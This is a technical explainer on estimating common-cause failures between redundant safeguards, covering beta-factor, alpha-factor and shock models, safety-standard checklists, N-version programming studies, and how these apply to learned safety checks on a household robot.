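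An older checklist, which Humphreys published in 1987, gives a wider range of β. The assessor grades eight factors from "a" (worst) to "e" (best), adds up the weights for those grades, and divides by 50,000. The result ranges from 0.30 if every grade is the worst to 0.001 if every grade is the best, and any improvement in a grade lowers it. The worst grade for procedures carries the most weight, 3,000 of a possible 15,100. Some field evidence supports that emphasis. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, found that operational factors contributed most to common-cause failures in historical railway data, whereas the IEC checklist concentrates on design.

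These scores record whether the designers took precautions that experts believe will help, and the conversion into a percentage is also expert judgement. They don't measure joint failures, so a β of 2% from the table is weaker evidence than a 2% overlap counted from actual failures.

### The 65-point list for machinery

Many robot builders work with a different standard, ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related control systems of machines. Its Annex F has a much shorter list. In its long-standing form, the points are:

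| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Physical separation of the signal paths | 15 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 |
| Protection against excess voltage, pressure and current | 15 |
| Components with a proven record | 5 |
| A failure analysis that the designers acted on | 5 |
| Training of designers in common-cause failure | 5 |
| Protection against electromagnetic interference or contamination | 25 |
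| Resistance to heat, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

A measure earns either all its points or none. A design with at least 65 of the 100 points passes, and the standard's simplified calculation then uses a β of 2%. A design with fewer points needs more measures. Unlike Annex D, this method assigns the same β to a design that scores 65 and one that scores 100.

A system can pass without any diversity, since the other measures add up to 80 points. This makes sense for hardware, where separation and shielding can prevent many of the shared causes, but less sense for learned safeguards. Two identical copies of one model could in principle pass based on their wiring and enclosures.

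### Three or more channels

In the original beta-factor model, a common cause fails every channel in the group, however many there are. As a result, the common part, βλτ/2, is identical in Rausand and Lundteigen's formulas for one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three systems. In the sensor example, a third sensor that could also act alone would reduce the total from 4.59 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.38 × 10⁻⁴, about 5%, which is too little to justify buying it.

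A shared cause often disables only some of the channels, so the standard multiplies β by a factor that depends on the arrangement. In the 2010 edition, the factor is 0.5 for one-out-of-three, 0.3 for one-out-of-four and 0.2 for one-out-of-five. It is 1.5 for two-out-of-three, because the system fails if a common cause disables any two of the three channels. The Norwegian PDS method, which Rausand and Lundteigen describe, uses the same factors for arrangements that need only one working channel, but 2.0 for two-out-of-three.

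The PDS factors follow from a second parameter, β₂, the probability that the third channel fails given that two already have. If each channel fails with probability *Q*, all three fail with probability β₂β*Q*. PDS sets β₂ to 0.5, again by expert judgement, which gives the factor of 0.5 for one-out-of-three. Using this value for a robot with a plan checker, a scene monitor and an action filter would require evidence that the third layer catches half of the hazards that get past the other two, which the standard does not provide.

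**The alpha-factor model** starts from failure events instead of components. The alpha factors are the fractions of these events in which one channel failed, two channels failed and so on. In the kitchen test, 150 demands had at least one safeguard failure. Only one safeguard failed on 120 of them and both failed on 30, so the alpha factors are 0.8 and 0.2.

To get from there to β, analysts count component failures. The 150 events include 180 misses, 60 of them in the 30 joint events, so a third of all misses are shared. That is more than three times the highest β in the IEC table. It slightly overestimates β, because two independent safeguards would also have missed about 8 of the 1,000 demands together by chance. For good hardware, such coincidences are so rare that analysts can usually ignore them. With three safeguards, the alpha-factor model requires a separate count of triple misses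 rather than an assumption about them.

**The shock model**, also known as the binomial failure rate model, describes how partial failures happen. Shocks, such as power surges, strike the whole group at rate ν, and each channel fails in a given shock with probability *p*, independently of the others. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example with three channels tested yearly. Each channel fails on its own 5 times per million hours, shocks arrive 10 times per million hours, and *p* is 0.2. All three channels fail in 0.2³ = 0.8% of shocks. If one working channel is enough, the probability of failure on demand is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, including 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ from shocks.

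The same numbers show how much the choice of model matters. Each channel fails 7 times per million hours in total, including 2 failures from shocks. A given pair fails together 0.4 times per million hours, so β for the pair is 0.4/7, or 5.7%. An analyst who knew only the failure rate and that β could calculate the chance that a common cause has failed all three channels in any of these ways:

| Model | All three channels down from a common cause |
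|---|---|
| Original beta factor: every common cause fails all channels | 1.75 × 10⁻³ |
| Beta factor with the 0.5 correction | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shock model | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

All three models agree perfectly about every pair, but the highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of five.

Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, show how much such models can differ in larger systems. They set six failure models to the same pairwise β and computed the average number of components that fail in the first failure event. With 30 components and β at 5%, the average ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 across the models. At 20% it ranged from 1.24 to 6.0, and at 50% from 1.94 to 15.

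The lowest averages come from the model in which a common cause fails everything, and the highest from a shock model. The first model's averages are low because most of its events are single failures and its common cause, though catastrophic, is rare. The models' formulas imply that three given components fail together at β times the failure rate of one component in the first model and at β² times that rate in the shock model. At a β of 5%, the two rates differ by a factor of 20. For ten components, the multiplier is 5% in the first model and 5% to the ninth power, or about 2 in a trillion, in the shock model. Pairwise tests of a ten-layer stack could not distinguish these cases.

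To use the shock model, analysts need to know how often shocks occur, including those that cause no channel to fail. Rausand and Lundteigen call this the model's main difficulty, since a power surge that does no damage usually leaves no record. Robot testers are better placed because they stage the hazards and can record the demands that every safeguard catches. They would still have to check the assumption that safeguards fail independently once a shock has occurred.

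### Safety integrity levels and performance levels

The failure probability determines which safety level a system can claim. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels (PL), from "a" to "e". For systems that people rely on often or continuously, both use the rate of dangerous failures per hour:

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
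| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | – |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | a |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, IEC 61508 uses the average probability of failure on demand instead. SIL 1 then covers 10⁻² to 10⁻¹, SIL 2 covers 10⁻³ to 10⁻², SIL 3 covers 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and SIL 4 covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, note that railway signalling and machinery use the hourly measure. A household robot meets hazards far more often than once a year, so the hourly bands apply to it too. Converting a joint miss rate to an hourly rate requires knowing how often demands occur.

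Common causes can lower a system's safety integrity level by two. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, derive the hourly failure rate for two independent channels. The first failure occurs at a rate of 2λ, and the remaining channel, which fails at a rate of λ, must then fail before the first is repaired. The pair's failure rate is therefore 2λ² times the average downtime, which is about half the test interval. For the two sensors above, this is 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, within SIL 4. Common-cause failures with a β of 10% add βλ, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and put the pair just inside SIL 2. With a β of 5%, it would be in SIL 3. One "yes" on the checklist that moves the score across a threshold could therefore raise the claim by a level, although the standard also sets conditions on the architecture and development process for each level.

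IEC 61508 also limits how low a failure probability or rate can be claimed for a single safety system. CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-6:2025* (2025), the European version of the draft for the next edition, gives the limits as a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ on demand, or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The draft presents these as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The ten-layer product in Dung and Mai's example, 10⁻¹⁰ per demand, is 100,000 times lower than the on-demand limit for a single system.

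### The third edition

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on Part 6 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), as did voting on the other six parts. In mid-November the IEC still listed the third edition as in development and the 2010 edition as the published one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until the new edition appears, an assessor should use the 2010 tables, then check them against the new ones.

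The CENELEC draft of Part 6 (March 2025) keeps the checklist and the shock model and adds two methods for estimating β, one for redundant devices on the same circuit board and one for complex semiconductors. The draft is marked as subject to change. IEC (2026) lists new requirements on common-cause failures in an annex to Part 2, and Part 4 gains the terms "common cause initiators" and "common cause coupling", which resemble root causes and coupling factors.

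Artificial intelligence enters the scope of Part 1 only through a clarification. IEC (2026) explains that the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to guidance elsewhere. Part 3, on software, will have a separate annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that phrase referred to software that engineers configure with data, such as tables of settings, so the title alone does not establish that the annex covers trained models.

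In the draft of Part 6, a section on safety systems with common elements uses a biped nursing robot as its example, with diagrams of the protection layers that control the risk of a collision. The section distinguishes redundant channels within one safety system from multiple protection layers, and classifies safety systems by how independent they are. The robot's layers share elements, so multiplying their failure probabilities would underestimate the combined probability of failure.

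Annex D covers only hardware-related common causes, which is its most important limit for learned safeguards. IEC (2010) describes the annex the same way for the current edition. The standard separates random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design and recur whenever the same conditions arise. According to the CENELEC draft, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. For these failures, IEC 61508 requires development and review practices that get stricter with each safety level, and treats the target failure rate as met if the developers have followed them all.

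A learned safeguard's misses are mostly systematic. If a plan checker approves a plan to heat a can of compressed air, the error does not come from a worn part that a yearly test could find. The checker will probably approve the same plan in every robot that uses the checker, however long the robot has been running, so a failure rate per hour of operation does not describe the weakness.

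## Why separately built safeguards miss the same cases

A learned safeguard's misses are mostly systematic, but chance still affects them in two ways. Nobody knows which demand will come next or, until the developers have finished, which demands the safeguard will miss.

Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1970s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter compares the results. Its supporters expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why the programs would still tend to fail together.

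### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Applied to the kitchen robot, the argument has four steps.

1. Imagine all the plan checkers that developers might produce from one brief, using the same methods. For each hazardous demand *x*, let θ(*x*) be the fraction of these checkers that would miss it. Later writers call θ the difficulty of the demand.
2. The expected solo miss rate, *p*, is the average of θ over all demands, weighted by how often each one occurs.
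3. Two teams each build a checker without any contact. The chance that both checkers miss demand *x* is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*).
4. The expected joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all demands. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

expected joint miss rate = *p*² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty across demands is positive unless every demand is equally difficult. Separate development makes the two checkers' misses independent on any single demand, but both are more likely to miss difficult demands, so across all demands they miss the same ones more often than if their misses were independent overall.

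Suppose that 90% of demands are easy, with a difficulty of 5%, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 55%:

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | Difficulty | Contribution to solo miss rate | Contribution to joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.225% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 5.5% | 3.025% |
| All | 100% | – | 10% | 3.25% |

If the two checkers failed independently, they would both miss 1% of demands. The other 2.25 percentage points of the joint miss rate are the variance of the difficulty. A miss by one checker is evidence that the demand was hard, because hard demands make up a tenth of all demands but 55% of those that the first checker misses. The second checker therefore misses 32.5% of the demands that the first one misses, compared with 10% of demands overall.

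Each added checker of the same kind helps less, because a larger share of the demands that reach it are hard ones. In this example, a third checker misses 52% of what gets past the first two, and a fourth misses 55% of what gets past the first three. Ten checkers together would miss about 1 demand in 4,000, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates gives 1 in ten billion.

The example also shows why a falling solo miss rate can be misleading. If the developers eliminate all misses on easy demands, the solo rate drops from 10% to 5.5%, but the joint rate only drops from 3.25% to 3.03%. If they instead halve the miss rate on hard demands, the solo rate drops less, to 7.25%, but the joint rate drops much more, to 0.98%.

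Eckhardt and Lee also show that adding versions doesn't always improve a majority vote if there are demands on which more than half of all versions fail. With the numbers above, a majority vote misses 6.4% of demands with three checkers, 6.0% with five and 6.1% with seven. With many more checkers the rate climbs back towards 10%, because the majority is then wrong on nearly every hard demand.

A single correlation coefficient probably can't capture this behaviour, because the chance of a shared error varies from input to input. β has the same weakness because it is also a single number. In the two-kind example, no constant β gives the right answer for two, three and ten checkers.

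The difficulty θ depends on how people build the safeguard as well as on the demand. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures* that developers who attended similar schools and use the same reference books may have the same blind spots, even if they never meet. The model represents those blind spots as demands with high difficulty. Sun and colleagues' burner request, which no model refused in simulation, may have a difficulty close to 1 for any checker built on today's language models.

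The population of possible versions of a learned safeguard includes every network that the same training procedure could have produced from a different random starting point. Retraining draws another version from that population, as does asking a language model to write the same checker again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made them cheap to produce. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, twenty versions from one model would still all miss the same case more often than if their failures were independent, unless all cases were equally hard for that model.

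The formula gives an average over all the pairs that two teams might build. Salako and Strigini note that some pairs have no failures in common, while in others one version fails every time its partner does. This average can help teams decide how to develop safeguards, but it can't replace testing the finished pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, likewise conclude that an assessor has to estimate the actual dependence between versions, and that this is hard.

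### Forced diversity

The kitchen robot's plan checker and scene monitor are different kinds of safeguard, so a demand can be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this by giving each development process its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B:

expected joint miss rate = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which puts the joint rate below the independent prediction. This happens if, on balance, the demands that are harder than average for A are easier than average for B. The joint rate is zero if every demand has at least one safeguard that never misses it.

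Suppose again that the plan checker misses 55% of a hard tenth of demands and 5% of the rest. The scene monitor misses 53% of its own hard tenth and 3% of the rest. The solo rates are then 10% and 8%, as in the kitchen test, and the joint rate depends on where the monitor's hard tenth lies:

| Demands that are hard for the monitor | Independent prediction | Expected joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
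| The same tenth as for the checker | 0.8% | 3.05% |
| A different tenth | 0.8% | 0.55% |

The upper row is close to the 3% the testers counted. The lower row would require something like a checker that does poorly on unusual wording, a monitor that does poorly on hidden objects, and scenes that rarely combine the two.

In *forced diversity*, engineers require teams to use different methods in the hope of reaching the lower row. Littlewood and Miller showed that different development decisions make different behaviour likely, but this doesn't guarantee negative covariance. For two-out-of-three systems, they found no simple rule for the best allocation that didn't depend on conditions nobody can check in practice. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the reasoning from software to hardware whose failure probability varies with the operating environment,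 and again finds that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence.

Littlewood and Miller also proved a result that doesn't require knowing the covariance. If two checkers built by method A have the same expected joint miss rate as two built by method B, then a mixed pair, with one checker built by each method, has an expected joint miss rate no higher than that. This follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so the average of θ_A × θ_B can't exceed the midpoint between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B².

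A diverse pair of checkers can be less safe than two checkers from the better method. If two checkers from method A would jointly miss 1% of demands and two from method B would jointly miss 9%, a mixed pair could jointly miss up to 3%.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated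 tests, which differed from program to program so that they would not filter out common faults.

Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the matching output of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

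More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, more than one would have failed on only about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

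Their published counts also show that redundancy would have helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average pair failed together on about 13. That is roughly 36 times as often as independence predicts, but still 54 times less often than one program alone. About 1.8% of a program's failures coincided with those of a typical partner, which corresponds to a β near 2%.

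Averages hide large differences between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs also failed on all 71, so neither would have helped as a backup. Another Virginia program and an Irvine program failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. Some of the most closely matched failures therefore came from students at different universities who had never worked together.

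Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. In another case, two programs overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. One failed 231 times because of it and the other 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

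Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also objected that the task was small and the testing inadequate. Their own project had produced six programs in six languages, and only one pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

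In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults can't test independence, because independence is about failures. In their experiment, many programs had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. They found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the group's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

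A later NASA experiment also found that the programs did not fail independently. It tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The development method was close to the one used at UCLA, and one of the critics took part.

The objections about scale apply more strongly to the size of the effect. Students wrote the programs, the longest of which had about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, drew on this experiment and a programming competition with thousands of entrants. They put the typical gain from adding a diverse version at one or two orders of magnitude. That estimate is useful for conventional software, but it doesn't transfer to a scene monitor that has never had comparable testing.

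### Keeping development teams apart

Eckhardt and Lee assume that teams work in complete isolation from each other, which real projects seldom achieve. Teams ask questions about the specification, and the manager's answers go to everyone. Salako and Strigini mention that Boeing decided against diverse application software for the 777 on the grounds that separating the teams would impede communication.

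In Salako and Strigini's model, a *common influence* is anything uncertain that affects both teams, such as the wording of a specification, a deadline or a set of test cases. They prove in their first theorem that, for two teams that work in the same way, replacing a shared draw of an influence with an independent draw for each team never raises the expected joint miss rate, provided nothing else changes.

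For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the author of a hazard list forgets pressurised cans. A safeguard misses the can 90% of the time if its list omits it and 5% of the time otherwise, so each safeguard alone misses it 13.5% of the time. If two safeguards use the same list, both miss the can 8.3% of the time. If two people write separate lists, each with the same 10% chance of forgetting cans, both safeguards miss it 1.8% of the time, although each one's own miss rate is still 13.5%.

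Separating an influence also helps teams that work differently, if it changes both teams' chance of a mistake in the same direction on every demand. Salako and Strigini give the example of a client who changes the delivery date, since having less time makes mistakes more likely for both teams. If an influence hurts one team on exactly the demands where it helps the other, sharing it is better than separating it. A manager could create that situation by letting the teams choose any algorithms as long as they choose different ones.

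Their third theorem shows that Littlewood and Miller's result on mixed pairs still holds when the teams share influences, so forced diversity doesn't depend on isolating the teams perfectly.

Removing every contact between teams doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Cancelling a shared round of testing would remove a common influence, but both versions would probably get worse. Correcting an error in the specification helps both teams, although the correction may also pass on a mistaken view of the problem. Salako and Strigini give no general rule for whether teams should talk to each other, and their theorems don't determine how large an improvement will be.

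Training data is one shared influence on learned safeguards. Two training sets of the same size, collected separately by the same method, would meet the conditions of the first theorem. Splitting one set in half would not meet them, because each safeguard would then learn from less data.

### Experiments on redundant neural networks

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) ran a small experiment that tested both a change of architecture and a split training set. They used five networks that recognise handwritten digits. Two were fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and three were convolutional, a design that scans an image for local patterns. Networks of the same design differed in how many bits they used for their internal numbers. Doran and Reif tested all five on the same 10,000 images.

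Their results for pairs make it possible to count how often both networks were wrong. The table takes the convolutional network with the coarsest numbers, which made 42 errors, and compares it with four partners:

| Partner | Partner's errors | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, finer activations | 49 | 24 | 0.2 |
| Convolutional, finer weights and activations | 39 | 27 | 0.2 |
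| Fully connected, coarsest numbers | 160 | 25 | 0.7 |
| Fully connected, finer activations | 151 | 24 | 0.6 |

More than half of the network's errors got past every partner, and changing the architecture made no visible difference. This is weak evidence about architecture in general, because the counts are small and the fully connected networks made about four times as many errors, which raises the overlap. But the result is consistent with some images being hard for both designs. Doran and Reif found it "unfortunate" that neither network's correct answers included all of the other's, since this meant that neither could serve as a backup for everything the other got right.

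Doran and Reif also split the 60,000 training images in half and trained two convolutional networks of the same design on different halves. One got 99.42% of the test images right and the other 99.56%. Adding their output scores gave 99.57%, about the same as the 99.58% for a single network trained on all the images. They considered the approach promising but did not report how often both networks were wrong.

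Changing the input had a more visible effect. One of the convolutional networks failed to recognise 11 images of the digit 8. When Doran and Reif rotated these images, the network recognised each of them at some angle, and ten of them at about 340°. This shows that the way a case is presented can make it hard for a network. It does not show that a rotated copy would make a good second channel, because Doran and Reif knew the right answer when they looked for a helpful angle.

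Bloomfield and colleagues, in a project on autonomous vehicles, found that retraining a network can also change which cases it gets wrong. They trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but 784 of the sessions it now got wrong, nearly half of its remaining errors, were ones it had previously got right. They warn that retraining a camera-based network could stop it compensating for a weakness in a laser sensor, even if its average performance improved.

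One experiment divided the work by type of case. On a small radio-controlled car, one model decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner, then passed the image to a specialist steering model. This beat a single model in early tests, but the first model sometimes chose the wrong specialist. A robot that selects its safeguards this way has a new shared component, whose mistakes affect everything after it.

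These experiments predate current language models, and none involves a robot arm. In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) argue that diverse networks can help reconcile machine learning with functional safety standards. How much diversity helps a particular pair depends on how far their failures overlap, and Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to estimate this overlap from experimental data where possible.

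### Changing the vendor or the architecture

In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the joint miss rate depends only on the solo miss rates and the covariance. If a new vendor's model has the same solo miss rate as the old one, switching to it lowers the joint rate only if it changes which cases are hard. A better model can also lower the joint rate by missing fewer demands of every kind, but the gain is small if the improvement is mostly on easy demands.

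Drain cleaner can look like cooking oil in dim light, and a second vision model from another company would have to work from the same dark image. A system that reads the bottle's label, or a rule that the robot may pour only from containers in a known place, could make the hazard easy to catch. Either might be a better safeguard to add than the second vision model, even if it misses many ordinary hazards that the vision model catches.

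Suppose the kitchen robot's owner keeps the plan checker, which misses 100 of 1,000 demands, and has to choose a monitor to add to it. Monitor C misses 50 of the demands, including 40 that the checker also misses. Monitor D misses 120, including 6 that the checker also misses. C alone misses fewer than half as many demands as D alone, but the pair with C misses 4% of demands and the pair with D misses 0.6%. The number to ask a vendor for is therefore the monitor's miss rate on the demands that the existing safeguard already misses.

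## Adapting the beta factor and the diversity checklist to learned components

Someone has to run a monitor and an existing safeguard on the same hazards before a vendor can report the monitor's miss rate on the demands that the safeguard misses. Early in a project nobody has done this, so a developer may want to score the design with a hardware checklist and read β from the table. However, learned safeguards only partly meet the assumptions of the beta-factor model. The model assumes that parts break at random at a steady rate, that redundant parts are alike, that β stays the same whatever the system has to respond to, and that self-tests find some failures in time.

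### Misses per demand instead of failures per hour

A hardware failure rate describes a part that works until it breaks. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, instead traces a learned component's errors to weaknesses caused by limits in the training data or the model's design. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose these weaknesses. The resulting misses do not build up between inspections, so the λτ/2 term in the hardware formula does not apply to them.

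A probability still makes sense because nobody knows which hazard will come next. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which is for use in motorway traffic jams. They treat a sensor's failure to detect a pedestrian as a random event and estimate its probability from data. They think ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, is a poor fit for such sensors because it calls for developers to fix every error they find, and a perception system will always miss some pedestrians.

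The hourly rate λ can therefore give way to the solo miss rate *p*, and the formula loses its test interval:

joint miss rate ≈ [(1 − β)*p*]² + β*p*

β is now the fraction of a safeguard's misses that come from a cause which also defeats its partner. Burton adds a condition, which is that the tests have to reflect the expected mix of inputs, because errors are not equally likely on all of them. The original hourly model still applies to the camera, power supply and processor underneath the safeguards, since these do wear out.

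### The kitchen robot's β

The alpha factors gave a β of about a third for the kitchen robot, but that figure includes joint misses due to chance. The following steps remove them.

1. Of the 1,000 demands, the plan checker alone missed 70, the scene monitor alone missed 50, both missed 30, and both acted on 850.
2. Assume that a shared cause defeats both safeguards on some demands, and that they miss independently on the rest. Among the rest, the monitor's ratio of misses to catches must be the same whether or not the checker misses. The number of chance double misses is therefore 70 × 50 / 850, or about 4.
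3. The shared cause accounts for the other 26 joint misses.
4. The model needs one miss rate for both safeguards. The geometric mean of 100 and 80 is 89.4, so β is 25.9 / 89.4, or 0.29.

That is still almost three times 10%, the highest value in the hardware table. An engineer who used 10% would predict about 15 joint misses in 1,000 demands, half as many as the testers counted.

The kitchen robot is invented, but the same calculation works on Yang's counts for software agents. For the two language-model judges, a shared cause accounts for about 27 of the 29 joint misses, which gives a β of 0.46. For the hand-written patterns paired with one judge, chance alone would produce about 8 joint misses and Yang observed 7, so β is effectively zero. These pairs show that β can be far above the hardware range or below it, but two pairs from one study can't establish a typical value for learned safeguards.

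Even a small β matters if the safeguards are good. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, respectively. If they fail independently, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. They note that supporting the same figure by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. These sensors miss about 0.2% of pedestrians on average, so a shared cause with a β of 1% would add 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the original estimate. The 1,000 encounters are far too few to distinguish a β of 1% from zero. The example assumes independence only as a starting point, and the full framework analyzes dependent performance separately.

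### Unlike safeguards

The geometric mean hides a difference between the kitchen robot's safeguards. Their 26 shared misses are 26% of the checker's misses and 32% of the monitor's. This difference matters little, but for the checker and monitor C, the alternative that missed 50 demands, the shares are 39% and 79%. Reporting one figure for each safeguard is better than reporting a single β.

The model fails in another way for monitor D, which missed 120 demands but shared only 6 of those misses with the checker, fewer than the 12 that independence predicts. Fitting this overlap would require a negative β, but Lagos and Ávila define β for a pair as the fraction of a component's failure rate due to events that also fail a given partner, so it can't be below zero. Setting β to zero comes closest, and it overestimates the joint miss rate by a factor of two, which is an error on the safe side.

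### A β that changes with the demand

Of the four assumptions, a constant β holds up worst. Suppose that the testers staged 100 of the kitchen demands in dim light:

| Lighting | Demands | Checker misses | Monitor misses | Both miss | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 100 | 40 | 35 | 22 | 45% |
| Good | 900 | 60 | 45 | 8 | 11% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 29% |

In a home where half of the hazards occur in dim light, the joint miss rate would be 11.4% instead of 3%, and β would be 46%.

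Training also changes β, and can raise it even when the checkers improve. In the earlier example with easy and hard demands, two checkers of the same kind have a β of 27%. If the developers eliminate every miss on easy demands, β rises to 54%, although the joint miss rate falls slightly. If they instead halve the miss rate on hard demands, β drops to 7%. A team with a target for β could therefore meet it by leaving easy misses unfixed, so developers should always report the joint miss rate next to β.

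### Failures that self-tests can find

The hardware checklist assigns a lower β to failures that self-tests detect, which assumes that one channel breaks before the other. Learned safeguards miss a hazard during the same few seconds, and a self-test would find no fault in a checker that approves a dangerous plan, because the checker is running normally. Repair also takes longer, because developers have to change the model or its instructions. Self-tests therefore don't justify a lower β for these misses.

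Self-tests still catch a frozen camera image, a lost network connection or an overloaded processor, and can stop the robot within seconds. Detectors that flag images unlike the training data are an intermediate case. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical Indian edition of the international technical report TR 5469, describes such detectors. It also cautions that simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong but confident answers. Such a detector is best counted as one more learned safeguard, since it has its own miss rate and may use the same camera as the others.

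### A β table rewritten for software

The nuclear industry provides the closest precedent for adapting the hardware table. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, studied a digital system that shuts down a reactor. It has four divisions, each with two processors that compare sensor readings with safety limits. All eight processors run the same software. The analysis has four steps:

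1. Estimate how often one processor fails. The software figure, 1.871 × 10⁻⁴, came from a model of human error during development, because there was very little test data.
2. Group the processors by what they share. All eight have the same function, hardware, software and manufacturer, and the two in each division also share a location.
3. Grade each group from A to E with the Humphreys checklist to get β, once for hardware and once, with new weights, for software.
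4. Multiply each group's β by the failure probability. Whatever is left after all the groups counts as independent failure.

The original beta-factor model puts each component in only one group. Bao and colleagues used a modified version, which Kančev and Čepin proposed in 2012, that lets a component belong to several groups. This version would suit a robot whose plan checker shares a camera with the scene monitor and a base model with the action filter, since each pair could have its own β.

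The software came out with a much higher β than the hardware of the same processors:

| Group | Hardware β | Software β |
|---|---|---|
| Two processors in one division | 0.123 | 0.568 |
| All eight processors | 0.045 | 0.429 |

For software, Bao and colleagues raised the checklist's highest possible β from 0.3 to 0.999 and increased some weights more than others. This is how much each item adds to β if it gets the worst grade:

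| Item | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 3.5% | 24.0% |
| Separation | 4.7% | 24.0% |
| Understanding | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Analysis | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Procedures and human interface | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| Safety culture | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Control | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Tests | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Total | 30.0% | 99.9% |

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) reason in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that redundant processors with identical software contain identical defects, so shared failures should make up a large part of the total. For software, "separation" now covers how similar the inputs are, and "tests" refers to tests of the software in operation. They also say they gave more weight to diversity and human interaction. The item for procedures and the human interface doubled in size, but its share of the maximum fell from 20% to 12% because other items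 grew faster.

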